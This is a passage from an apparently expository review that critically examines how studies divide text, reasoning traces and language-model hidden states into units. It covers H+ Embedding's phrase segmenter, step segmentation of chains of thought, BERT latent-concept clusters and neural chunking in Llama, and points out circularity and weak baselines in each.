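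He and colleagues also tested whether knowing that a word ends a sentence improves predictions, after accounting for the number of open links and similar measures. It helped considerably in predicting the measures that change at the last word, but only a little in predicting surprisal or the distance between neighbouring states. They conclude that next-word prediction is less sensitive to sentence endings than the internal representations are. But surprisal and the distance both peak one word later, and the test marked only the last word. Marking the first word of the next sentence instead might have given a different result.

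Sentence endings are also much more frequent than event boundaries. GPT-4 divided the memoir stories, which were about 1,500 words each, into a median of 13 events. With a peak after every sentence, a researcher could not tell which sentences end an event.

### How H+ Embedding finds search phrases

Designers of search systems face a similar choice of units. Some systems represent a whole document as one list of numbers, which can hide details, while others keep a separate list for every token, which takes a lot of storage. *H+ Embedding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for medical and scientific searches that uses phrases such as "type 2 diabetes" as its units.

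The system is based on the language model Qwen3-0.6B, which Zhang and colleagues altered so that each token's hidden state reflects the text on both sides of it. The segmenter then gives every token one of three labels: B if it begins a phrase, I if it continues one, and O if it stands alone. If each word is one token, the labels for "treatment for type 2 diabetes" would be O, O, B, I, I, which gives the units "treatment", "for" and "type 2 diabetes". The segmenter is a conditional random field (CRF), which chooses the most probable sequence of labels for the whole text rather than labelling each token separately.

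The system averages the hidden states within each phrase. For every phrase in a query, it finds the most similar phrase in a document, then adds up these similarities, giving important phrases more weight.

These boundaries combine two of the sources described above. The segmenter takes hidden states as input, but it learned from labels produced by another language model. Zhang and colleagues had asked that model to divide texts into small, self-contained units of meaning. They did not use search results to train the segmenter.

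### A high score against one annotator

Zhang and colleagues had two annotators divide 200 English and Chinese texts. They then scored eight ways of placing boundaries against the first annotator's marks. The second column of scores covers only phrases of two or more tokens and counts a phrase only if both of its ends are correct:

| Method | Boundary F1 | F1 for phrases of two or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
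| CRF segmenter | 0.899 | 0.680 |
| CRF with a list of medical terms | 0.894 | 0.674 |
| Labels from the teacher model | 0.899 | 0.680 |
| Whole words | 0.808 | 0.000 |
| Random phrases of matching length | 0.734 | 0.092 |
| Two tokens at a time | 0.552 | 0.107 |
| Three tokens at a time | 0.405 | 0.050 |
| Equal chunks | 0.294 | 0.033 |

The stored teacher labels were identical to the segmenter's output, so the third row is not a separate result. In their main text, Zhang and colleagues report a score of 0.900 and describe a different reference, which keeps every boundary that either annotator marked.

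The random baseline has the same phrase lengths as the segmenter's output but ignores the text, and it still scores 0.734. This is high because most units are single tokens, so most gaps between tokens contain a boundary. If roughly 73% of the gaps do, marking every gap would have a precision of about 0.73 and a recall of 1, for an F1 a little over 0.8. That would be much of the way from the random phrases' score to the segmenter's, but marking every gap is not among the eight methods tested. The scores for longer phrases are more convincing, at 0.680 for the segmenter and 0.092 for the random phrases.

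The first annotator's marks were initially missing for two texts, and this annotator accepted the segmenter's output unchanged for both, so the segmenter is certain to get a perfect score on them. Two texts out of 200 can raise the average by at most 0.01, so the direct effect is negligible. It would be a more serious problem if the annotator had also seen the segmenter's output for other texts, because the readers of the memoir hesitated to reject a mark that was already there.

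### What the second annotator changes

The two annotators agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.166 and a boundary F1 of 0.436. The first placed an average of 16.0 boundaries per text and the second placed 4.6.

Much of this disagreement may be about how finely to divide a text. Even if the first annotator had marked every boundary the second did, their averages of 16.0 and 4.6 boundaries would give an F1 of only 2 × 4.6 / (16.0 + 4.6), or 0.45. The actual F1 of 0.436 is close to this, so the second annotator may mostly have marked a subset of the first's boundaries. The comparison is rough because 0.436 is an average over texts of different lengths.

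The segmenter's score depends heavily on the choice of annotator. A method that reproduced the first annotator's boundaries perfectly would score 0.436 against the second's. The segmenter's boundary F1 of 0.90 therefore shows that it divides text much as one person did, but gives little reason to expect that another person would divide it the same way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the reference.

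Combining the two sets of marks does not solve this. A reference that keeps every boundary from either annotator is at least as fine as the first annotator's, so the second's preference for longer units is largely lost. The event study had the advantage of 20 readers, whose marks could be averaged, and of instructions on which size of unit to mark.

### Boundaries that people accept and boundaries that help a search

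A segmenter built for search should also improve the search results. For 168 of the annotated queries, Zhang and colleagues compared how well the segmenter matched the first annotator with how much the results improved when the system used phrases instead of tokens. The rank correlation was 0.007, so agreement with this annotator did not predict any gain in search quality.

With 168 queries, this result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. An unstable reference also pushes correlations towards zero, because a score against one person's marks partly reflects that person's quirks. The result rules out a strong link between the two measures, but there could be a weak one that a reference from many annotators might reveal.

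The position of the boundaries affects the search. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of the phrase lengths within each text, which moved the boundaries but kept the number and lengths of the phrases the same. On four sets of search tasks, with up to 128 units per text, this lowered the quality of the top ten results from 61.9 to 61.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, a small but statistically significant drop. This result is better evidence that the boundaries matter for the task than any match with an annotator, because it measures the effect of moving them.

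Equal chunks performed very differently on the two standards. They had the lowest boundary F1 of all eight methods, at 0.294. But on the 15 sets of tasks that were not in Chinese, they gave the best results when the system could keep only four units per text, scoring 35.1 compared with 24.3 for the segmenter's phrases. This is probably because four equal chunks cover the whole text, while four short phrases leave most of it out. With 32 or more units per text, the segmenter's phrases did best.

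## Steps in a model's written reasoning

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and can run to hundreds of paragraphs.

Researchers need to divide a trace into steps so that they can say where an error occurs in a long trace, or choose points at which a system can stop a model that has already found the answer. They can also test whether one part of a trace matters by replacing it with something incompatible, letting the model continue and checking whether the answer changes. The results of such work can depend on where the steps begin and end.

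In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) surveyed how other researchers divide reasoning traces into steps and found no agreed definition of one. Some split traces at sentences or blank lines, some use signals from inside the model, and others ask a language model to mark the steps.

### Ways of cutting a trace

Sentences are easy to find, but a step in mathematics often takes several. According to Belkhiter and colleagues, blank lines are the most common choice of boundary between steps. A program can find them instantly and consistently. However, *StepWiser* (2025) points out that a blank line can separate an explanation from its equation. To avoid some bad splits in code and algebra, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) counts a blank line as a boundary only if it follows the end of a sentence.

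Among the methods that use the model's internals, *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) places boundaries where the model gave its own next token an unusually low probability. This often happens at the start of a new step, but also at digits. *Thought-Aware KV Cache Compaction for Reasoning via Adaptive Attention Matching* (2026) places boundaries where the attention that tokens receive changes by more than twice the median change. Such a rule will find boundaries in almost any text, so they have to be checked against an independent reference, just as much as those from embedding-based segmentation do.

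Language models can consider a trace's content when splitting it into steps, but *Reasoning Jury* warns that their cuts vary between runs and that they may alter the text while copying it. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) prevents such alterations by keeping the text fixed and having the model decide only where the boundaries go. *AbductionBench* (2026) instructs the labelling model to follow the trace's numbering or paragraphs wherever they mark steps, so these cuts partly repeat the formatting of the model under study.

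*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared the steps produced by a rule based on marker words with those produced by GPT-5 Mini. Across 545 traces, 91.5% of the rule's steps matched and 8.4% were too long. But GPT-5 Mini had also helped choose the marker words, which may explain some of the agreement.

Boundaries marked by people would be a better reference, but few studies collect them. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between two annotators who marked changes of direction in mathematical reasoning, far above the 0.166 for search phrases. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) also reports good agreement, but one of its authors had already divided the traces for all the annotators, so the agreement covers only the labels.

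### Blank lines as the model's own boundaries

The model under study also produces the blank lines in its reasoning, so a researcher who splits the text at them is taking units from the model, just as with hidden states. But blank lines are visible, so anyone can read the paragraphs and judge whether they make sense as steps.

*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) defends using blank lines as boundaries between steps by reporting that about 90% of occurrences of "Wait" come right after a blank line. Changes of direction therefore usually follow a blank line, but most blank lines might not be followed by a change of direction.

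*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested whether blank lines mark shifts in meaning. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether the meaning shifted between two short passages. They found a shift across 33.5% of the blank lines in one dataset and 28.0% in another, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% within paragraphs. Blank lines therefore indicate a change in meaning much more reliably than arbitrary cuts, but about two thirds of them do not mark a shift.

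The measured contrast may be somewhat too large. Each passage was about 35 tokens long, and when two passages came from the same paragraph, they were taken from its beginning and end. In the traces that Belkhiter and colleagues studied, paragraphs averaged only 28 to 46 tokens. If the paragraphs here were similar, the two passages would often have overlapped, making a shift between them hard to detect.

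### Paragraphs compared with sentences

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, defined 17 labels for mental processes, such as deduction, proposing a hypothesis and checking earlier work, and allowed several labels per paragraph of reasoning. Of the paragraphs in their collection, which came mostly from DeepSeek-R1, 82.2% had exactly one label, about 16% had two and 2% had more.

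Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled 267,693 of the 277,534 paragraphs in the main analysis. The researchers labelled the other 9,841 by reviewing labels that their automated system had proposed and correcting them where necessary. People tend to accept a label that is already there, so the measured agreement between Gemini and the researchers, a kappa of 0.811, is probably too high. Kappa was 0.594 when all categories, including the rare ones, counted equally.

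On a random subset of 100 traces, splitting the text into sentences instead of paragraphs raised the share of units with exactly one label from 73.2% to 89.0%. It also raised the number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3, which increased the annotation work by a factor of 1.63. Chen and colleagues conclude that paragraphs are a practical compromise.

The increase is weak evidence that sentences are better units, because shorter pieces contain fewer processes wherever the cuts fall. A fair baseline would be the same traces cut at random into 182 pieces. The percentages also make the improvement look larger than it is, since the number of pieces with more than one label fell from about 30 paragraphs per trace to about 20 sentences.

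The choice of unit also changed how common each process appeared to be. When the unit was the sentence, the share of deduction rose by 6.15 percentage points and the share of organising information fell by 3.34. Chen and colleagues had reported that organising information was just over 4 points more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones. The choice of unit may affect correct and incorrect traces equally, but the 3.34-point fall is nearly as large as the difference they wanted to explain.

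### How the cut changes a result

A preregistered study, *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026), reproduced a finding that a model is more often right if its uncertainty falls at every step. Cochran stopped each trace after every step, had the model finish it five times, and measured uncertainty by how much the five answers differed. With Qwen2.5-7B, traces with steadily falling uncertainty were right more often than others by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and by 27.5 points on the harder MATH-500.

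The analysis needs at least two usable steps, so Cochran excluded problems with fewer. The share excluded ranged from 0% for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 14.0% for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. This happened because the prompt asked for each step on its own line, but the segmentation rule cut only at blank lines. When Mistral followed the instruction literally, the rule treated the whole trace as one step.

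Cochran looked more closely at 100 Mistral traces. The rule had excluded 14 of them, but all 14 had at least two steps when cut at every line break. Across the traces examined, cutting this way would raise the median number of steps from 2 to 8 for Mistral and from 7 to 25 for Qwen.

The rule also affected the traces that remained. If uncertainty varied at random, three measurements would decrease steadily one time in 6, and five measurements one time in 120. The median GSM8K trace had three measurements for Mistral and five for Qwen, which partly explains why uncertainty fell steadily in 69% of Mistral's traces but only 56% of Qwen's. Cochran calls the mismatch a defect and warns against comparing these percentages between models. Cochran planned to compare segmentation rules but has not yet done so.

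Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, tried other ways of cutting reasoning traces into steps. They measured the model's average uncertainty about the next token in each step and counted unusually large jumps between steps. From five traces per question, they compared the one with the fewest jumps to the one with the most. When they cut at blank lines, one model answered 53% of a set of competition problems correctly in the traces with the fewest jumps and 27% in those with the most.

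With blocks of 2,048 tokens, the two choices scored exactly the same in all nine comparisons. Gwak and colleagues count this as a sign of robustness because the order did not reverse, but the measure probably could not detect jumps at this block size. A change counted as a jump only if it was more than three standard deviations from the average change, which is mathematically impossible with fewer than 11 changes. A trace therefore needs at least 12 blocks, or more than 22,000 tokens, to contain any jump. If all five traces were shorter than that, both choices scored zero.

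Cutting at words such as "But" and "Wait" kept the expected order in most comparisons and reversed it in some. Each set had only 30 questions, so several of these differences amount to two or three answers.

### Clusters of steps

In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used hidden states to sort steps into kinds. They prompted models to reason step by step and split the text at markers such as "Step 1:". In one question, Cameron flew because it was faster than driving, and the model had to predict what he would do next. Llama-3B analysed the situation in step 1, considered the options in step 2, evaluated them in step 3 and chose "find a hotel" in step 4.

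For each step, Yu and colleagues took the last-layer hidden states of its tokens, reduced each to 128 numbers and combined them into a matrix. They added this matrix to those of all earlier steps in the trace. The 64 largest eigenvalues of the total, which measure its size along its main directions, then represented the step. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorted the steps into five clusters. Finally, the researchers read the steps in each cluster and gave it a name. These are the clusters for Llama-3B on questions about social situations:

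| Name | Description, in short | Average position in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Option Analysis | Lays out the setting before the choices | 1.16 |
| Problem Framing | Picks out key facts and defines the question | 1.58 |
| Answer Synthesis | Compares each option with the context | 2.14 |
| Scenario Description | Summarises characters, actions and setting | 3.09 |
| Detailed Option Evaluation | Draws the reasoning together into a conclusion | 6.47 |

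Several names do not fit their descriptions. "Answer Synthesis" is described as comparing options, and "Detailed Option Evaluation" as drawing the conclusion. Yu and colleagues write that most traces move from scenario description through option evaluation to answer synthesis, but answer synthesis has an earlier position than scenario description. Some names may be in the wrong row. Nothing else in the study would have revealed such a mistake, because none of its measurements uses the names.

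Yu and colleagues present the average positions as support for their interpretation, but the method itself partly produces this order. Suppose each hidden state were a single number and every step had ten tokens with the value 1. The matrix for each step would be the sum of the squares, which is 10, and the running totals over four steps would be 10, 20, 30 and 40. A clustering algorithm would separate early steps from late ones even though all the steps are identical. The same happens with full matrices, because adding a step cannot reduce any eigenvalue.

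The other checks are also largely circular. K-means puts similar points together whether or not there are real groups, so the clusters could look well separated in a plot even if there were none. Yu and colleagues also simulated sequences of clusters and compared them with the real traces, but they took the transition rates for the simulation from those same traces. The simulated clusters came in exactly the same order as the real ones in seven of nine cases.

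### What would make the names a test

To test the five names, the researchers would give them, with their descriptions, to annotators who had not seen the clusters. The annotators would assign a name to each step, and the researchers would compare these choices with the clusters. They would have to remove the step numbers first, since "Step 1:" reveals the step's position. As a baseline, they would group the steps by position alone. If the names fit those groups as well as they fit the clusters, clustering by hidden states adds nothing beyond position.

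The annotators should also work on held-out steps. The researchers would name the clusters using one set of questions, then assign steps from new questions to the nearest clusters. Gao and colleagues found that held-out data do not help when the test reuses the distances that formed the clusters. Held-out steps can help here because the test would be human judgement, which played no part in forming the clusters.

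A third control would repeat the procedure on shuffled data. Before adding up the matrices, researchers could replace each step's hidden states with those of a step at the same position in another trace. The new clusters would keep any link with position but lose the link with each step's text. If people can name the new clusters just as convincingly, the original names are not evidence that the hidden states represent different kinds of reasoning. This is a risk because annotators in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random directions in BERT as often as for neurons.

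Names that passed these tests would be meaningful to people, but researchers would still need an intervention to show that the model treats the steps in a cluster alike.

### The same names in a later study

In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this clustering method, including the running total, but with seven clusters instead of five and mostly different models. They write that each cluster captures "a distinct conceptual function such as problem framing", and they give checking and recalling facts as other examples. "Problem framing" was also one of the names in the earlier study. They looked at example steps from the new clusters, but they report no blind annotation or shuffled control.

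Wei and colleagues focus on what they call reasoning energy, which measures how much the relationships between a step's tokens change from layer to layer. In Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the cluster that typically comes last often had the highest energy. They suggest that drawing the evidence together is the most demanding part of the reasoning. In Phi-4-mini, the last cluster had the lowest energy, and they suggest that the final step in mathematics is easy once the rest is done.

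Both explanations assume that the last cluster contains a particular kind of reasoning. If the clusters mainly reflect where a step falls in the trace, the results show only that energy differs between early and late steps. Wei and colleagues also used energy and the sequence of clusters to predict wrong answers. On GSM8K with Llama, this gave an F1 of 0.527, compared with 0.514 for trace length alone and 0.532 for both together. The predictor does not use the clusters' names, so this result does not depend on them.

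## Groups of similar hidden states named after they are found

Before anyone clustered reasoning steps, researchers grouped words with similar hidden states and then named the groups. They wanted to avoid deciding in advance what a model should have learned. A probe for nouns can only find nouns, but clusters might reveal categories that no linguist has proposed. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan et al., 2022) describes this as interpretation from the model's perspective.

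### A thousand groups of words in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues took 250,000 sentences from news published in 2018. They left out function words such as "the", as well as words that occurred only once or more than ten times. This left about 210,000 word occurrences. For each one they took BERT's hidden state, averaging over the tokens if BERT had split the word into several. A word that appears in two sentences has two hidden states, which may end up in different groups.

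Dalvi and colleagues used a clustering algorithm that starts with every occurrence in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least variation. They stopped at 1,000 groups, or about 210 occurrences per group. Two standard methods for choosing the number of groups gave unreliable results, so they chose a number that avoided very large and very small groups.

Some groups are specific. One group in the last layer contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and a neighbouring one contained decimal numbers used for sums of money. Standard part-of-speech tags put both in the same category. Another group combined "Moms" and "Granny" with "Maid" and "housekeeper". It also included "housekeeping", from a headline praising welfare staff for their good housekeeping.

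Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen groups from the last layer and judged 243 of them, or 87.1%, to be meaningful. This is evidence that people find the groups meaningful, but three features of the study weaken it. Annotators could count any similarity in meaning, grammar or form, so a shared word ending was enough. The reported kappa of 0.61 measures each annotator's agreement with the final consolidated answers, which the annotators' own answers helped determine. The study also had no control groups, such as groups from an untrained copy of BERT.

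The study did not test whether BERT treats the members of a group alike. Researchers could test this for the group of female roles by replacing the hidden state of "housekeeping" with the group's average and checking whether BERT becomes more likely to predict "she" later in the sentence.

### Matches with linguistic categories

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 last-layer groups with existing categories. A group counted as a match if at least 90% of its occurrences had the same label:

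| Category | Groups that match | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 30% | Classifier built on BERT |
| Casing, such as an initial capital | 23% | Spelling |
| Semantic tags, such as "person" or "month" | 9.6% | Classifier built on BERT |
| Supertags (how a word combines with its neighbours) | 8.7% | Classifier built on BERT |
| Position in a short phrase | 6.3% | Classifier built on BERT |
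| WordNet, a dictionary of word senses | 3.9% | Dictionary |
| First word of a sentence | 3.5% | Position in the text |
| Shared letter sequence | 2.0% | Spelling |
| LIWC, a set of psychological word lists | 1.5% | Word lists |
| Suffix | 0.5% | Spelling |

These percentages overlap, since a group of surnames matches both "proper noun" and "initial capital". *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), a companion study of seven models, found that more than 98% of the groups that matched on casing consisted of names. The 23% for casing may therefore reflect names more than capital letters.

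A match shows only that a group lies within a category. If a group matches "proper noun", thousands of other proper nouns may still be spread over hundreds of other groups. Small groups also match more easily. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a group containing just "good" and "great", which would match "adjective". They found similar overall patterns with 600 and with 1,000 groups.

When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of matching groups rose from 30% to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser parts of speech. But merging tags cannot lower the share, because a group in which 90% of the words are past-tense verbs is also at least 90% verbs. A fairer test would compare this rise with the rise from merging the tags at random into nine sets of similar sizes.

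Even 30% is far above what random groups of this size would reach, unless nearly all the words had the same tag. An untrained copy of BERT would be a harder baseline to beat, because it would probably give similar hidden states to many occurrences of the same word. A group made up of a few unambiguous words would then match a part of speech even though the model had learned no grammar.

A low match does not show that BERT lacks a category either. Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2020) report in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax* that standard clustering works poorly on hidden states because each state consists of so many numbers. They trained the clusters together with a transformation that maps the states into a smaller space, and found that multilingual BERT contains a surprising amount of information about English syntax.

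### Why a later study reports 83% to 87%

In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) report that 87% of BERT's groups match a part of speech, as do 83% of RoBERTa's and 86% of those from XLM-R, a multilingual model. They also studied the last layer, used the same clustering algorithm and required 90% of a group to share a tag, so neither the layer nor the criterion explains the difference from 30%.

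The main difference is that they had first trained these models to tag parts of speech. They also used 600 groups instead of 1,000, text from the Penn Treebank instead of recent news, and the treebank's human labels. They selected words differently too, taking up to 20 occurrences of each word that appeared at least five times.

*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT before and after fine-tuning, using 600 groups and a stricter matching threshold of 95%. Before fine-tuning, at most 23% of the groups in any layer matched a part of speech. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the figure was close to 84%. After fine-tuning on sentiment, it fell below 5% in the final layers.

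The figure of 87% is therefore weak evidence about the categories that BERT forms when it learns to predict words. A model trained to produce tags from its last layer will tend to bring words with the same tag together there. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues clustered words from the training data and compared the groups with the same labels the model had learned to reproduce. They present the result as a check on their clustering method, and it does show that the method can recover a distinction the model is known to make.

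In the same study, the researchers intervened on RoBERTa models trained to classify sentences. They subtracted the average state of the most relevant group from the hidden state that a model uses for its decision. This changed 44.0% of the predictions about sentiment and 46.4% of those about toxic comments, but only 8.8% of those about whether one sentence follows from another. Subtracting random vectors of the same length changed at most 0.6%.

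This is evidence that the direction of the group's average affects the model's predictions, which clustering alone cannot show. But random vectors are a weak control, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses. A better control would subtract the average of a different group with the same label. If that changed as many predictions, the effect would come from what positive reviews have in common rather than from anything specific to the group.

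### Labels from a relative of the model under study

Four of the categories in the table depend on labels from classifiers built on BERT, which the developers trained on text annotated by people and then used to label the news. Sajjad and colleagues did the same in the companion study. On test sentences, their part-of-speech classifier was 96.69% accurate, and the other three were between 94.90% and 96.91% accurate.

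The labels come from people, but the classifiers use BERT's representations to apply them to new text. Suppose BERT represents the surname "Baker" much like the names of occupations. The clustering would put it in a group of occupations, and the classifier might tag it as a common noun for the same reason. The group would then look purer than it is, which is the shared-source form of circularity. Mistakes that the classifier does not share with the clustering put wrong labels into pure groups and make them look less pure than they are.

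An error rate of 3.3% means about 7,000 wrong labels among 210,000 occurrences. If they were spread evenly, an average group of 210 would contain seven, which matters only for groups close to the 90% threshold. But shared errors would be concentrated in particular groups. Twenty-one wrong labels could make an average group look 90% pure when its true purity is 80%, so 7,000 could do this to about 330 groups, more than the 297 that matched a part of speech.

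This worst case is very unlikely, but the classifier's accuracy does not rule it out. The error rate may also have been higher on the news text than on the test sentences, because Dalvi and colleagues kept only fairly rare words.

The companion study offers some evidence that shared errors did not inflate the results a lot. If they had, the two English BERT models should have benefited most. But across all layers, only 13% and 16% of their groups matched a part of speech, compared with 17% to 26% for the other five models. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

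To measure the effect of using a classifier's tags instead of human ones, researchers could cluster ordinary BERT's hidden states for sentences from the Penn Treebank, which already has human tags. They could then calculate the share of matching groups with each set of tags and compare the results. The classifier must not have trained on these sentences, since it would then reproduce the human tags more accurately than it would tag new sentences. For the news text, annotators could tag a sample of words from the matching groups without knowing which group each word came from.

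### Language models as namers

Some later studies also use a language model to name the groups. The groups come from the hidden states of the model under study, but the names reflect how another model interprets the members of each group. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) nevertheless describes the resulting labels as "derived not from external ontologies but from the model's own internal organization".

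*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) tells the naming model that the listed tokens cluster together and trigger a similar internal pattern. This prompt discourages the answer that the tokens have nothing in common. The study's classifiers do not receive the names, so their results cannot depend on them. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) replaces hierarchical clustering, which needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 hidden states, with a learned list of typical states. The paper assumes that tokens in the same group share aspects of meaning, which a test of the names would have to check.

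Yu, Dalvi and colleagues tested such descriptions by asking ChatGPT how a word or sentence was related to its group and having human judges assess the answers. The judges found the description of the group accurate in only 22 of 50 cases. The researchers had deliberately not told ChatGPT what the model predicted. When they included the prediction, ChatGPT explained how the prediction fitted the group whether or not it was correct.

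### Neural chunking

*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea of chunking from psychology, where it refers to how people make sense of a stream of sounds or images by picking out recurring patterns. The paper proposes the reflection hypothesis, that the activity of a well-trained network mirrors the regularities in its training data. If so, recurring patterns of activity should correspond to recurring patterns in the text.

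In H-Net, a chunk was a piece of text. Here it is a region of possible hidden states, shaped like a ball around an average. A chunk has a set of neurons (positions in the hidden state), their average values m, and a limit Δ. A hidden state h belongs to the chunk if

‖h − m‖² / d ≤ Δ

The distance is the sum of squared differences over only the chosen neurons, divided by d, the total number of neurons. As an invented example, suppose a hidden state has four numbers and the chunk uses the first three, with averages (1, 2, 0) and a limit of 0.05. For the state (1.2, 1.8, 0.2, 5), the fourth number is ignored and the other three squared differences add up to 0.12. Dividing by 4 gives 0.03, which is below the limit, so the state belongs to the chunk.

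Researchers could draw such balls around any collection of hidden states, even those of an untrained network, so their existence is not evidence for the hypothesis.

Wu and colleagues find chunks in three ways:

- **Discrete sequence chunking** is for small networks. It sorts each neuron's values into a few levels, so that a hidden state becomes a string of digits such as 221103343111. It then repeatedly merges strings that often occur next to each other, much as a tokenizer builds words from letters.
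- **Population averaging** starts from a known word or pattern. For "cheese", it averages the hidden states at the last token of each occurrence in a training passage. It keeps the neurons that stay close to their average every time, and sets Δ to the largest deviation among these occurrences. It tries 40 levels of strictness and keeps the one that best separates "cheese" from other words in the training passage.
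- **Unsupervised chunk discovery** uses no words or labels. It learns a fixed number of vectors, adjusting them so that each hidden state points in nearly the same direction as at least one of them.

Of the three methods, only population averaging requires researchers to know in advance what to look for. A chunk for "cheese" is meaningful to people because the researchers chose the word. Finding it can therefore support a claim about the model, but not the claim that units taken from the model are meaningful.

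### Small networks trained on ABCD

The first tests used 12-neuron recurrent networks, which read a sequence one letter at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The networks learned to predict the next letter in sequences where the researchers had planted the pattern ABCD among other letters. After discrete sequence chunking, a lookup table from strings of digits to letters identified the current letter perfectly on test data.

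This is weak evidence for the reflection hypothesis, because the network calculates each hidden state directly from the current letter. Even an untrained network would probably have different states for different letters.

Wu and colleagues' comparison of trained and untrained networks is more informative. The task was to predict the next letter in sequences of Es that also contained the words ABCD, CDAB and AB. After "CD", the network has to predict E if the word is ABCD and A if it is CDAB. Over ten runs, trained networks had more distinct states than untrained ones, and the number of chunks in their activity was close to the number of words in the sequence. Training therefore seems to have added distinctions between contexts. The untrained networks' activity was more regular, so regularity alone is not a sign of learning.

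The chunk vocabulary of the trained networks was larger than the true vocabulary. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network may have several chunks for one word, but acknowledge that the clustering may have created too many.

They also intervened on the networks. When they replaced the hidden state with the one for A, B or C and gave the network the next letter as input, it predicted C, D or E respectively. In another experiment, a network that had learned ABCD and JKLMN had to learn ABCDLMN. Inserting the hidden state that normally precedes L right after ABCD helped it learn the new word faster, but changing only the input letters did not.

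These interventions support the claim about the model, since the states determine what it predicts. But a recurrent network's only memory is its hidden state, so replacing the whole state would change the prediction no matter how the researchers had divided the activity into chunks.

### Detecting "cheese" in Llama

Wu and colleagues then used population averaging on Llama-3-8B. In every layer, the chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" correctly detected many occurrences of these words in a new passage, with few false alarms. The method also detected many of the 100 most common English words in Llama and three models of other designs. It worked less well for prepositions, perhaps because their representations vary more with context.

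The training passage and the new passage are both short essays praising cheesecake that mention a graham cracker crust and call cheese and cake "a match made in heaven". The test therefore measures whether the chunk recognises the word in nearly the same setting. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results on BERT suggest that a fair test would need a different kind of text, such as a chemistry article about cheese.

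A simple lookup of the token is also a very strong baseline. Wu and colleagues note that detection is usually perfect in layer 0 because every token has a fixed starting state there, so a lookup can detect a word before the model has processed anything. Like a successful probe, the results in later layers do not show that the model uses the word as a unit.

The researchers also tested stories, not just single words. They took 20 stories in which somebody goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts, and extracted a chunk that the stories shared at the ends of sentences. This chunk was active in new stories with the same structure but not in control stories. Distinguishing the structure from the topic would require controls with the same vocabulary in a different order.

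Population averaging detected the three cheesecake words better than the individual sparse autoencoder features that responded most strongly to them. The comparison favours the chunks because population averaging used marked occurrences of each word to choose its neurons, their averages and the limit. The autoencoder learned its features without labels and used the marked text only to select features and set thresholds. A probe trained on the same marked words would be a fairer comparison. The result shows that a detector built for "cheese" detects "cheese" better than a general-purpose feature does, but it doesn't show which of the two is closer to the model's own units.

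The interventions are better evidence about the model because they show that activity in a chunk's neurons affects what the model writes. When Wu and colleagues set these neurons to their average values for "cheese" at one point in a prompt, Llama's continuation turned towards cheese. When they set the neurons to zero, Llama could leave out the word even in response to prompts designed to elicit it.

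Wu and colleagues give examples of these effects but do not report how often they occur. They also do not compare these neurons with an equal number of others. This comparison matters because a loose tolerance can include most of the neurons in a layer. Setting them all to their "cheese" values would then be much like inserting the word into the prompt, and would provide little evidence of where the chunk begins and ends.

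### Two thousand chunks from *Emma*

Unsupervised chunk discovery is the closest of the three methods to the work on BERT, because it forms groups before interpreting them. Wu and colleagues ran Llama on sentences from Jane Austen's novel *Emma* and learned 2,000 chunks for each layer. They then labelled the words with part-of-speech tags and calculated how strongly each chunk correlated with each tag.

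The labels came from a perceptron tagger, a simple program that does not use Llama's hidden states. This avoids the problem with the BERT classifiers, although the tagger makes mistakes of its own.

Wu and colleagues report the chunk that correlates most strongly with each tag. They conclude that some chunks are "purely responsible" for certain tags, such as the one for possessives, and that others correlate very strongly. Varying the number of chunks from 500 to 8,000 made little difference.

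Picking the best of 2,000 chunks and reporting its correlation on the same text inflates the correlation, and for rare tags the effect can be large. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used the first 5,000 words of the novel for this analysis, an average of two or three words per chunk. Suppose a tag applies to only two of those words, and a chunk counts as active only where it is the best fit. Some chunk has to be the best fit for the first of the two words. If that chunk is the best fit for just one other word, with a different tag, its correlation with the tag is about 0.5, even if the chunks have nothing to do with grammar.

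Common tags have the opposite problem. If a tag applies to 500 words and a chunk covers only three words, all with that tag, the correlation is only about 0.07. The measure therefore depends heavily on how frequent the tag is. Researchers could choose the best chunk for each tag in one half of the novel, measure the correlation in the other half, and compare it with the result for shuffled tags.

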